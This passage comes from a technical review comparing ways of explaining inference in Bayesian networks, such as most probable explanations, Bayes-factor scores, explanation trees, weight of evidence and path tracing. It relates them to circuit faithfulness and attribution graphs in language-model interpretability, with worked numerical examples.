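Small changes to the model can reverse that choice. Yuan and colleagues made the connections slightly unreliable and got 42.62 for B and C, 39.44 for A and 35.88 for B and D, which moved B and C into first place. Most of the change comes from the connection between A and the output, which works with a probability of only 0.9, while the other connections all work at least 98.5% of the time. A's likelihood therefore falls to 0.90, while that of B and C falls only to 0.97. Raising that probability to 0.95 puts A back in first place, with 41.6 against 41.2 for B and C.

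Yuan and colleagues argue that B and C are the better explanation, because the pair starts out less probable than A (0.015 against 0.016) and ends up more probable (0.394 against 0.391). That is correct for their network, but a modeller would often have to guess a connection's reliability, and here reasonable guesses could favour either explanation.

The gates' own failure probabilities matter just as much. With perfect connections, B and C overtake A on GBF when C's failure probability rises from 0.15 to just above 0.16, because the pair's prior then exceeds 0.016. MPE is no more stable than GBF. Poole and Provan note that lowering C's failure probability to 0.12 changes the most probable assignment from "B and C" to "A alone".

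GBF does better when someone redraws the network without changing what it represents. In an example that Yuan and colleagues take from earlier work, Mr. Smith is healthy with probability 0.8. If he is healthy, he goes hiking with probability 0.9, and if he is unhealthy, he stays home with probability 0.8. He survives his holiday with probability 0.99 if healthy, 0.9 if unhealthy at home and 0.1 if unhealthy and hiking. Given that he comes back alive, the most probable explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking, with a joint probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.71.

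Now suppose the modeller replaces "hiking" with a hundred equally likely trails. Each trail gets a hundredth of the 0.71, so the most probable explanation becomes "unhealthy and stayed home", at 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.14. Mr. Smith's health in the top explanation has changed only because the trails are listed separately. The GBF of "healthy" is 0.99 / 0.74 = 1.34 in both versions, and it ranks first in both. This is so close to 1 that "healthy" hardly counts as an explanation, which seems right, since his survival was unsurprising.

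The problem with ranking trails in a Bayesian network may also arise when researchers rank the parts of a neural network. They can treat an attention head as one component or divide it into smaller ones. A method that keeps the components with the largest individual effects could keep the head if it is treated as one component, but drop all of its pieces if it is divided.

### Explanation trees

Scoring every partial assignment is practical for four gates but not for forty. In 2005, Flores and colleagues proposed building explanations one variable at a time. Their explanation tree starts with the variable that gives the most information about the other unobserved variables, makes a branch for each of its values, and repeats this along each branch. A branch stops growing when a new variable would add too little information or when the branch becomes too improbable. Each complete branch is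 a candidate explanation, and the method chooses the one with the highest posterior probability.

Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff (2008) objected in *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks* that this method can pick a variable because it reveals a lot about the other hidden variables, even if it has little to do with the observation that needs explaining. The method also ignores the direction of causes, so it can explain the rain by the wet grass.

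Their causal explanation tree chooses the variable with the most causal influence on the observation. To measure this, they use the probability of the evidence when someone forces a variable to take a value, written P(e | do(x)), instead of merely seeing that value. Forcing the grass to be wet doesn't make it rain, so wet grass drops out as an explanation. They score a branch h by

log [P(e | do(h)) / P(e)]

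and they treat observations that need no explanation as background. Someone who wants to know why the grass is wet, and already knows that it rained, can get the rain as an answer.

For the four gates, the causal tree starts with A, which carries 1.48 bits of information about the current, compared with 1.21 for B. Every explanation in the tree must therefore begin with the state of A, so "B and C are defective" can appear only as "A is sound, and B and C are defective". Yuan and colleagues see this as the basic weakness of both kinds of tree, because both look for the best single variable at each step, while B matters mainly in combination with C or D.

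Another problem with the causal score is that it also ties the 37 sufficient explanations in this example. No gate has a parent, so forcing a gate to be defective has the same effect on the current as finding it defective. The score is therefore the logarithm of the likelihood minus a constant, and all 37 explanations have the same likelihood.

### The cost of finding the best explanation

The trees were a response to the difficulty of these searches, which Kwisthout (2011) reviews in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*. Finding the MPE is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. This holds even if every variable has two values and no more than two parents. Checking one complete assignment is easy, since it only takes multiplying entries from the probability tables, but n yes-or-no variables have 2ⁿ assignments.

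MAP is harder still. There may again be exponentially many candidates, and scoring even one requires summing over all the variables outside the chosen subset, which can itself take exponential time. MAP remains NP-hard even on networks that have no loops when arrow directions are ignored, although many other calculations are easy on such networks.

Kwisthout shows that finding an approximate, "good enough" explanation is also NP-hard, for any reasonable definition of "good enough". But MPE becomes manageable when the network's variables form small clusters with few links between them. MAP needs a further condition, such as a best explanation with a high probability or only a few variables to sum over.

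*Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2014) proposes a shortcut for MAP. Most of the variables outside the subset hardly affect which explanation is most probable, so the program sums only over those that seem relevant and gives the rest random values. It finds the most probable explanation for those values, repeats this with new random values, and picks the explanation it found most often. The most frugal explanation is the one that is most probable for the largest number of settings of the variables treated as irrelevant.

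A vote is different from an average, as a small example of Kwisthout's shows. An ignored variable has three equally likely values, and there are three candidate explanations:

| Explanation | First value | Second value | Third value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| h₂ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| h₃ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

MAP averages over the values and picks h₂. The frugal method picks h₁, which wins in two cases out of three.

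Kwisthout tested the method on random networks of 40 variables, with five to explain and five observed, and reported results for 91 of them. When the program ignored all 30 remaining variables, its explanation was on average 66% as probable as the true MAP answer and ranked about 26th. Summing over the five most relevant variables raised the relative probability to 82% and the rank to about 11th. Summing over every variable above a moderate relevance threshold, about 15 on average, gave 91% and a rank between fourth and fifth.

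These results are encouraging, but determining exactly which variables are relevant is NP-hard, so in practice practitioners have to estimate relevance. Solving the frugal problem exactly is also harder than solving MAP. The shortcut helps only when one explanation leads the vote by enough that a few samples can identify it.

Circuit researchers face the same kind of search. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,500 edges, which allow 2³²⁵⁰⁰ possible subgraphs, and scoring each one requires running the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that discovery algorithms typically find only approximately optimal circuits. A published circuit is therefore the best that one search found, and a better one may exist.

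### Which scores agree with people

Supporters of each score mostly defended it by pointing out that it gave the answer they found intuitive. Pacer, Williams and colleagues, in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (2013), asked other people for their judgments. They used two networks that earlier researchers had chosen to show off rival methods. One was the four gates with perfect connections, and the other had three variables: a gene, a vaccine and a disease.

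In the second network, half of a population of aliens carry the gene. Carriers are more likely to have had the vaccine (75%, against 25% of the rest), and the disease strikes with these probabilities:

| | Not vaccinated | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| No gene | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gene | 0.7 | 0.6 |

For an alien with the disease, the most probable explanation is that it carries the gene and was vaccinated, with a posterior probability of 0.50. Including the vaccination is odd, since the vaccine protects against the disease. This explanation ranks first only because most carriers have been vaccinated. The most relevant explanation (MRE) is the gene alone, with a generalized Bayes factor (GBF) of 2.3. The causal score ranks "gene and no vaccine" first because forcing that combination makes the disease most likely.

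Pacer and colleagues presented each network as a story, with one version about alien diseases and another about lake ecology. In the disease version of the four gates, a fever required two proteins. One disease produced both proteins, another produced only the first protein, and the other two each produced only the second protein. Participants saw the base rates as numbers out of 1,000 and could look back at them while answering.

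In the first experiment, 109 people wrote the single best explanation in their own words. Another 79 signed up but dropped out, ignored the instructions or failed a check that they had read the material. For the gene network, 73% chose "gene and no vaccine". For the four gates, 43% gave B with C and 40% gave A. In the second experiment, 165 people used a slider to rate ready-made explanations, thirteen for the four gates and six for the gene network.

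For the first experiment, Pacer and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and how often people gave each explanation. For the second, they counted how many of a method's top k explanations were also in a participant's top k, averaged this count over participants, divided it by the length of the whole list, and added up the results for every k. A perfect match would score 7 on the four gates and 3.5 on the gene network.

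| Method | Correlation, gene network | Correlation, four gates | Summed score, gene network | Summed score, four gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 0.32 | −0.06 | 2.64 | 5.26 |
| MRE | 0.83 | 0.20 | 2.96 | 5.43 |
| Explanation tree | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.55 | 4.99 |
| Causal explanation tree | 0.93 | 0.22 | 3.00 | 5.60 |

MRE and the causal score did better than the other two in every column. Their correlations on the gene network were statistically significant (p = 0.017 and 0.003), although that network allows only eight possible explanations. On the four gates, their correlations were weak, at about 0.2, and just missed significance (p = 0.074 and 0.055).

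The summed scores are less impressive than they look, because a random ordering would average about 4.85 for thirteen explanations and about 2.53 for six. The plain explanation tree therefore did hardly better than chance. Ties raise this baseline. MPE scores only complete assignments, which left eleven of the thirteen explanations tied, and a random method with the same ties would average about 5.17, compared with MPE's 5.26. The causal score also tied many of the thirteen, so its lead over MRE on the four gates may be partly due to how the measure treats ties.

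The table scores the tree methods as if they could consider every explanation. When Pacer and colleagues limited them to the branches the trees produced, the causal tree's correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.06 on the four gates and from 0.93 to 0.77 on the gene network. A tree that starts with A or B can't contain both of the most popular answers, so it was bound to miss the answers of at least 40% of the participants. The causal method's way of evaluating explanations seems sound, but its method of searching for them is weak.

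The paper's printed formula for MRE divides an explanation's likelihood by the sum of its rivals' likelihoods, without weighting them by their probabilities. That version would rank explanations exactly as likelihood does and produce the same 37-way tie. But Pacer and colleagues describe the tie as a problem unique to the causal score, so they presumably calculated the weighted version that Yuan and colleagues define. The weighting lets GBF distinguish A from the explanation that includes all four defects.

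People's near-even split between A and B with C is harder to interpret. Pacer and colleagues found it surprising that so many chose B with C, which is more complicated and slightly less probable than A. A also scores highest on GBF, but only by a small margin, so people would split roughly this way if they judged by something like GBF with a little noise. The two explanations also have almost equal posterior probabilities, but posterior probability fits people's judgments badly because it ranks other explanations highly too, such as "D is sound".

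### What a circuit's score measures

A circuit's faithfulness resembles a likelihood, with the circuit as the explanation and the model's behaviour as the evidence. Researchers measure it by intervening on the model, so it is causal in the way Nielsen and colleagues wanted. But it shares likelihood's weakness, because the full model explains nothing yet always scores F = 1, just as four defective gates guarantee current. Unlike an extra defect, which never blocks current, an extra head can lower a circuit's score if it works against the right answer. Still, a faithfulness score alone gives no reason to prefer a small circuit to a large one that scores equally well.

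The behaviour to be reproduced can be a task score, such as the difference between two names' logits, or the model's whole output. In the second case researchers usually measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities p and the circuit's probabilities q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) × log [p(t) / q(t)], summed over every possible next token t

The divergence is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the distributions differ more. The two scores can disagree. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.70, "John" 0.02 and "the" 0.28, while a circuit gives them 0.35, 0.01 and 0.64. Both make "Mary" 35 times as probable as "John", so the circuit's logit difference matches the model's exactly. But the circuit's most probable next word is "the", and the divergence is 0.27. The logit difference is suited only to the contrastive question of why the model predicts "Mary" rather than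 "John", so anyone asking why it predicts "Mary" at all needs the divergence.

With resample ablation, the score depends on which other input supplies the replacement values, and researchers usually average over many of them. As in Kwisthout's table, the candidate with the best average may not be the one that does best in most cases. One circuit might keep the right answer slightly ahead under nearly every replacement, while another does very well under a few and fails under most. Reporting how often the right answer stays ahead, along with the average, would distinguish the two.

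None of these scores measures what the bottom half of GBF measures, namely how well the evidence could be accounted for if the explanation were wrong. Some come part of the way. The normalised score F subtracts the result for an empty circuit, which is a single and very weak rival. Tests of minimality compare a circuit with versions of itself that lack a part, so all the rivals are pieces of the same proposal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a good explanation should be "hard to vary", by which they mean that no small edit improves the following quantity:

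log P(data | explanation) − complexity of the explanation

This includes rivals that differ slightly from the proposal, but not completely different explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that explained the same model on the same algorithmic task with incompatible mechanisms. Each explanation seemed valid when judged alone.

GBF can't fill this gap directly, because it weights the alternatives by their prior probabilities. A Bayesian network supplies these, such as the 1.6% probability that gate A fails. A trained transformer has no such priors, since all its heads are present on every run and its weights don't give the probability that one subgraph rather than another is "the" mechanism. Researchers therefore have to choose which alternatives to compare a circuit with, and their choice can determine the result.

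Li and Subramani's circuits mostly looked specific when compared with random components, but much less so when compared with the circuit for a different task. Likewise, Rai and colleagues' addition circuit easily outperformed the entity-binding circuit on addition but only matched the mixed circuit.

Random subgraphs are the easiest alternatives to generate and to outscore, because most of them break the model. A more demanding test would compare the circuit with plausible circuits of the same size, such as those found for a similar task, by another search method, or on a different sample of prompts. A score of 0.9 is good evidence that the researcher has found the right parts if these alternatives score 0.3, but little evidence if they score 0.88.

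## Tracing how the input leads to the conclusion

The scores in the last section rank explanations of an observation, but they don't show how the observation changed the probability of a particular fault. Suermondt and Cooper built a program called INSITE, described in *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference*, to explain why the evidence affects the probability of a given variable. A full explanation has to cover how much each finding (observed value) contributed and which path its influence followed through the network.

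### Weighing each finding

The statistician I. J. Good measured what a finding e contributes to a hypothesis h by its weight of evidence:

W(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

This is the logarithm of the generalized Bayes factor, put to a different use. The last section kept the evidence fixed and compared explanations, whereas here the hypothesis stays fixed and the findings share the credit. Taking the logarithm turns Bayes' theorem into a sum:

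log posterior odds = log prior odds + W(h : e)

The odds of a hypothesis h are the probability of h divided by the probability of not h. A finding with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, and one with a negative weight counts against it. Each finding's weight is calculated given the earlier findings, and the weights add up to the total change in the log odds.

*Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks* (Almond, Madigan and Mosurski, 1997) presents the weights in an evidence balance sheet, which lists every finding with its importance for the hypothesis. Lacave and Díez point out that a finding's importance on the sheet depends on the order in which the user enters the evidence. The four gates show how much the order can matter.

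The hypothesis that C is defective has a prior probability of 0.15. Someone observes that current flows, then tests A and finds it sound. With perfect connections, current flows with probability 0.1144 if C is defective and 0.02584 if C is sound. In base-10 logarithms, this finding's weight is log (0.1144 / 0.02584) = 0.646. Given the current, A is sound with probability 0.860 if C is defective and 0.381 if C is sound, which adds log (0.860 / 0.381) = 0.354. The total is 1.0, so the two findings multiply the odds that C is defective by ten. The probability that C is defective rises to 0.44 after the first finding and 0.64 after the second.

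If the user enters the same findings in the opposite order, A's soundness gets a weight of 0, because it has no bearing on C until the current is observed. Once A is known to be sound, current can only come through B and either C or D. The probability of that is 0.1 if C is defective and 0.01 if C is sound, so the current gets the whole weight of 1.0.

| Order of entry | Weight of "current flows" | Weight of "A is sound" | Total |
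|---|---|---|---|
| Current first | 0.646 | 0.354 | 1.0 |
| A first | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The contrast is even sharper if A turns out to be defective. That fully explains the current, so C's probability returns to 0.15. A user who enters the current first sees +0.646 for the current and −0.646 for A, which looks like two strong findings in conflict, while a user who enters A first sees zero for both.

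All of these balance sheets are correct, because each weight measures what a finding adds to the ones before it. The weights depend on the order unless the findings are independent of one another, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. MYCIN's certainty factors needed the same condition. Averaging over both orders would give a weight of 0.823 to the current and 0.177 to A's soundness, but ten findings have more than three million orders, and an average doesn't describe what the user learned at each step. A program that displays a balance sheet should at least display the order too.

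The same measure can help choose the next test. Almond and colleagues calculate a test's expected weight, the average weight of its results if the hypothesis is true. If C is defective and someone has already seen the current, testing A has an 86% chance of adding 0.354 and a 14% chance of subtracting 0.646, so its expected weight is 0.21.

### Following a path through the network

Unlike a balance sheet, INSITE shows how a finding reaches the hypothesis. It looks for chains, which are paths from the evidence to the variable of interest. It first discards the parts of the network that can't affect the answer given what the user has observed, then lists the remaining chains. For each chain, it works out how strong the influence is and whether it agrees with the overall result. It highlights the chains that agree, shades those that conflict, and can describe them in words. According to Lacave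 and Díez, INSITE works with any algorithm for computing the probabilities, but the computation it needs for its analysis grows exponentially with the number of nodes and arrows.

Haddawy, Jacobson and Kahn (1997) adapted this approach in BANTER, a program that teaches medical diagnosis. One of their cases is a 41-year-old woman with abdominal pain who tenses her abdominal muscles when a doctor presses on them, a sign called guarding. The probability of gallstones starts at 0.128. BANTER reports that guarding alone would raise it to 0.175, her age alone would raise it to 0.172, and all the evidence together raises it to 0.227. It then prints the paths: gallstones cause an inflamed gallbladder, which causes guarding, and age influences gallstones directly.

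Real networks can contain a great many paths, so BANTER has to choose. By default it considers only paths below a maximum length of seven. If more than five remain for a finding, it ranks them by strength and uses length to break ties. To calculate strength, it first measures how much the finding e changes each node N on the path:

impact(N ; e) = Σ |log [P(n | e) / P(n)]|, summed over the values n of N

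The strength of the path is the smallest impact along it. Lacave and Díez describe this as the smallest plain difference in probability, but the original measure uses logarithms of ratios, which can give a different result. A rise from 0.1% to 1% counts for nearly three times as much as a rise from 40% to 60% with logarithms, but less than a twentieth as much with plain differences.

A more serious flaw is that the weakest-link rule measures the nodes and not the links between them. Suppose a finding strongly changes both X and Y, but by separate routes, and the arrow from X to Y makes almost no difference. The path through X and then Y still gets a high strength because every node on it changed. BANTER would then show the user a step that carried hardly any of the influence.

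Haddawy and colleagues identify another problem with their system, BANTER. It selects influential findings by entering each one alone, but looks for paths with all the evidence in place. It can therefore select a finding and then find no path for it, because another finding blocks the path. They expected this to be rare, since designers usually put observable variables at the edges of a network.

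### Signs and stories

Henrion and Druzdzel first studied how people reason by asking participants to think aloud about Harry's sneezing. They then mentioned small paw prints on the furniture and, after that, a small dog barking next door. Most participants easily reasoned that the prints made a cold less likely, because they suggested a cat, and that the barking made a cold more likely again, because the dog could have left the prints.

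The exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. Henrion and Druzdzel give the dog a prior probability of 0.1 and a 0.5 probability of barking. Each animal leaves prints with probability 0.5, and other causes produce prints with probability 0.1. The probability of a cold is 0.52 after the sneeze, falls to 0.27 after the prints, and rises to 0.45 after the barking.

Their first method of explanation, qualitative belief propagation, follows such changes from node to node and records only their direction. An arrow from X to Y is positive if X never makes Y less probable, whatever the state of Y's other parents. Evidence can travel along an arrow from cause to effect (predictive inference) or against it (diagnostic inference), and in both cases the signs multiply. It can also pass between two causes of the same observed effect, which they call intercausal inference. Here that step has a minus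 sign, because each cause explains the other away. The barking affects the cold in four steps:

| Variable | Before barking | After barking | Sign | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.18 | 1.00 | + | Diagnostic: only a dog barks |
| Cat | 0.82 | 0.62 | − | Intercausal: the dog accounts for the prints |
| Allergy | 0.80 | 0.60 | − | Predictive: only a cat sets it off |
| Cold | 0.27 | 0.45 | + | Intercausal: the sneeze needs another cause |

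The main strength of the method is that a reader can check each of these steps without arithmetic. But the signs don't indicate the size of an effect, so the explanation would look the same if the barking had raised the probability of a cold by only 0.001. And when a positive and a negative path meet, the combined sign is often unknown.

Participants more often made up scenarios, which are short causal stories that fit the evidence, and compared how plausible they were. This strategy became the second method. The program lists the most probable scenarios in which the hypothesis is true and the most probable ones in which it is false. When the sneeze is the only evidence, the main scenarios are the two combinations compared earlier, a cold with no cat and a cat allergy with no cold.

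Adding up every scenario gives the exact answer, but leaving some out can change it. Using only Harry's two main scenarios would lower the probability of a cold from 0.52 to 0.49, making it slightly less likely than not. Like the most probable explanation, scenarios compare possible states of the world without showing how the program calculated its answer.

### Factor arguments

Factor arguments combine the routes of INSITE with a numerical estimate of what each route contributes. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, defines an argument as a subgraph that leads from one or more findings to the target through the network's probability tables, or factors. At each step, the evidence about some variables in a table implies evidence about another variable Y:

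effect on Y = Σ (table × evidence about the other variables) / Σ (table)

Both sums run over every variable in the table except Y. The division removes what the table implies about Y before any evidence is added. Repeating this calculation from the findings to the target gives the argument's effect, and the argument's strength is the logarithm of the resulting odds.

Sevilla demonstrates the method on ASIA, the chest-disease network. The patient has an abnormal X-ray and bronchitis but no tuberculosis, and the target is lung cancer. The program finds two arguments. In the first, the X-ray is evidence that the patient has either tuberculosis or cancer, and the absence of tuberculosis then makes cancer more likely. This argument has a strength of 2.98 in natural logarithms, which would turn even odds into about 20 to 1. In the second, weaker argument, bronchitis is evidence of smoking, which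 causes cancer.

The program joined the X-ray and the tuberculosis result in one argument because neither has its full effect without the other. It combines arguments when the effect of the combined argument differs from the product of their separate effects by more than a threshold. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the test with two fair coins and a variable that is true only if both land heads. Learning that one coin landed heads multiplies the odds that the variable is true by 3. Multiplying the two effects gives a probability of 0.75, but two heads make the variable certain to be true, so the program presents them together. INSITE and BANTER have no such test.

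The step formula is a heuristic, and it gives a poor estimate on the four gates. It ignores the prior probabilities of B and D, in effect treating each as equally likely to be sound or defective. Given the current and a sound A, it multiplies the odds on C by 2, when the correct factor is 10. It correctly raises C's probability, but only to 0.26 instead of 0.64.

Sevilla ran 200 random queries on ASIA and another 200 on ALARM, a patient-monitoring network with 37 variables. He measured the error against message passing, a standard algorithm that is exact only on networks without loops. Both networks have loops, so the reference values were approximate. The baseline ignores the evidence and gives the prior probability.

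| Network and method | Median error | Mean error | 95th percentile | Mean error in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA, arguments | 5.0 points | 7.8 points | 27.8 points | 1.28 |
| ASIA, baseline | 5.5 points | 17.2 points | 87.0 points | 1.49 |
| ALARM, arguments | 3.4 points | 8.6 points | 37.3 points | 2.01 |
| ALARM, baseline | 10.7 points | 22.4 points | 81.8 points | 2.06 |

The arguments do much better than ignoring the evidence when error is measured in percentage points, mostly because they avoid that baseline's huge errors. But they barely improve on it in ALARM when the measure is log odds, which gives more weight to errors in probabilities near 0 and 1. In that range, a user might care about the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a thousand.

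Sevilla and colleagues later tested seven networks with 5 to 37 variables and found mean errors of 0.07 to 0.14 and rank correlations of at least 0.92 with message passing. The arguments are therefore a good guide to which outcomes the evidence makes more probable, but they are not accurate enough to reconstruct a probability from.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers follow a language model's computation from a prompt to the next token. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose parts are meant to be interpretable. Each of these parts, called a feature, reads the residual stream at one layer, becomes active if its input passes a threshold, and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.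 The researchers train the transcoder to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had ten million features, of which an average of 88 were active on each token. When it replaced the MLPs, the most probable next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. The test prompts excluded the easiest cases, because they were limited to those the original model had answered correctly with a confidence below 80%.

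A substitute that is wrong half the time can't explain the model's output directly, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They add an error node at each layer and token position to supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine the positions each head draws information from, and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

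Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

edge = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the edges into t add up to its total input, before the threshold is applied. Together with nodes for the prompt's tokens and the possible outputs, these edges form the attribution graph. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completes with "basketball", the graph has two main paths. One leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote naming any sport. The other leads from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football".

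Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The researchers ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output:

influence = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A is the matrix of rescaled edges, and each power covers paths of one length. This is a better measure than BANTER's, because it multiplies the links themselves and so penalises a path that contains a weak one. It also has the opposite weakness to Henrion and Druzdzel's signs, since it keeps the sizes and discards the directions. (The edges in the finished graph still have their signs.)

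By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The researchers show the effect of different node thresholds on a prompt about an invented organisation's acronym:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
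| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The graph's completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than from error nodes or pruned parts. It differs from the completeness of a circuit. A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. On one example prompt, before pruning, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because losses accumulate over successive steps. If a fifth of the input is unexplained at every step, only 64% can be traced back through two steps and 51% through three.

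Letting each feature write to many layers therefore helps, because it shortens the paths. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness on the same prompt was almost as high, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, estimates that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples are among these successes, so good scores on one prompt don't show that the method usually works.

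### Sharing credit between inputs

Attribution graphs avoid the balance sheet's order dependence. The edges into a feature are terms in a sum, so each has the same value in whatever order the reader considers them. The units are also comparable, because the difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between them. The IOI score of 3.56 for "Mary" over "John" would be 1.55 in the base-10 units used for the gates.

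However, an input's fixed share doesn't always show what would happen without that input. Suppose a feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 1, and two earlier features contribute 0.6 each. Each gets half the credit in the graph, but removing either one switches the feature off. The linear sum is exact for the run that took place, but finding out what would happen in a different run requires carrying out that run.

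Freezing attention also hides the influence of some inputs entirely. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a story that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not why the head attended to it.

The IOI circuit would probably have the same problem, since its S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend. The researchers suggest crediting pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to, but the number of pairs grows quadratically. Franco's 2026 work on IOI addresses the gap instead by studying the signals that pass between attention heads.

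Inactive features are missing too, unless the researcher adds them by hand. For the four gates, "A is sound" is an ordinary finding and can have a large weight. In a language model, the equivalent might be a "can't answer" feature that stays off because the model recognises a name. To find such features, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

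### The unexplained remainder

A balance sheet accounts for the whole posterior probability. C's prior log odds are −0.753, the findings add 1.0, and the sum of 0.247 corresponds exactly to the posterior probability of 0.64. The path methods don't guarantee a complete account. BANTER prints at most five paths for each finding and doesn't estimate how much influence the others carry. Factor arguments do imply a probability, so a program could print it next to the network's own answer to show the user how much the two differ.

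Attribution graphs do better than the path methods because they show the unexplained remainder as error nodes. Sometimes these nodes make up most of the graph. In one example, a user requests malware using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace where the refusal began.

Most readers see simplified diagrams, which the researchers draw by selecting nodes from the pruned graph and combining similar ones. They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a maths problem. Leaving these parts out is sensible for teaching, but it means that readers can't infer much about the diagram from the full graph's score. A published diagram would be easier to judge if it came with its own completeness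 score, even a low one.

### Putting the steps into words

In a Bayesian network, the builder has named the variables, so the main difficulty is describing the relations between them. BANTER's builders write a phrase for each direction of each arrow, such as "influences" and "is influenced by". Sevilla and colleagues choose the verb automatically, using "causes" for a step from cause to effect and "is evidence that" for the reverse. They also add an adverb based on the change in log odds, with "strongly" for a change between 1 and 10 and "moderately" for one between 0.5 and 1.

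These adverbs can mislead. An outcome whose probability rises from 1% to 3% becomes "strongly" more likely, while one that rises from 50% to 70% becomes only "moderately" more likely. Henrion and Druzdzel cite an experiment in which the phrases people chose depended more on the difference between two probabilities than on their ratio or odds. By that standard, the rise from 50% to 70% should get the stronger adverb. Printing the two probabilities next to the adverb would solve the problem.

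A well-chosen verb isn't enough to explain some steps. *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks* (Sember and Zukerman, 1990) gives the example of a variable with three possible values. New evidence raises the support that the variable's causes give the first value by 10%, yet the probability of that value falls from 0.45 to 0.43. Their program generates the explanation that support for the second value rose by over 20% and that other evidence had nearly ruled out the third, which left the first two in competition. Sember and Zukerman acknowledge that such explanations ignore some interactions, but defend this on the grounds that a full account would be much longer. The approach works well because it starts from what the user would have expected.

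When describing an attribution graph in words, choosing the verbs is easier than choosing the nouns. Each edge is positive or negative, so "promotes" and "suppresses" accurately describe its direct effect in the substitute model. To choose the nouns, someone has to work out what each feature represents. The researchers mostly do this by reading examples of text that activate the feature, and then they combine features that play the same role. In one graph, they merge three features for the word "digital" into a single node because only the word's initial D matters for the acronym.

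Researchers labelling a neural network's features made many mistakes even with simple addition. From text examples alone, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this mistake because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For a feature that seems to represent harmful requests, there is no complete list of cases to check.

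## Deciding what to leave out

BANTER and attribution graphs both keep explanations short by dropping the weakest parts. Bayesian network researchers also looked for tests that would remove a part only if it added nothing to the explanation. Circuit researchers have a similar aim, which they divide into completeness (the circuit includes every part that matters) and minimality (it has no unnecessary parts).

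### Parts that make no difference

The generalized Bayes factor discourages unnecessary claims by giving them a lower score. Shimony (1993), in *Relevant Explanations*, removes them with a separate test for irrelevance. In the form that Lacave and Díez give, a fact x doesn't belong in an explanation w of the evidence e if

P(e | w, x) = P(e | w)

Suppose the evidence in the four-gate example is that current flows, and the explanation is that B and C are defective. With perfect connections, these two defects guarantee the current, so its probability is 1 whether or not the states of A and D are specified, and the explanation can omit them. It can't omit C, because if we know only that B is defective, the probability of current is 0.247. Among the explanations that omit only irrelevant variables, Shimony's method picks the most probable. Here it picks "A is defective", with a probability of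 0.016, over "B and C are defective", with a probability of 0.015.

The test stops working when the gates are even slightly noisy. Suppose a defective gate lets current through 99 times out of 100. If B and C are defective, the probability of current is now 0.9801 when A and D are sound and 0.9999 when they are defective too. These probabilities differ only slightly, but the test requires them to be equal, so the explanation has to include all four gates. The noise also changes the preferred explanation from a defect in A to a complete assignment, "B and C defective, A and D sound". Among complete assignments, this one has a joint probability with the current of 0.0130, against 0.0109 for a defect in A alone.

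Shimony recognised this instability and expected it to be worst in networks whose probabilities come from data, since two measured frequencies are almost never exactly equal. The remedy is a tolerance, δ. An explanation may omit some variables if the lowest probability of the evidence, over all the states those variables could be in, is at least 1 − δ times the highest. For the noisy gates, the length of the explanation depends on δ:

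| Tolerance δ | Gates that "B and C are defective" must also mention |
|---|---|
| 0 | A and D |
| 1% | A |
| 2% | None |

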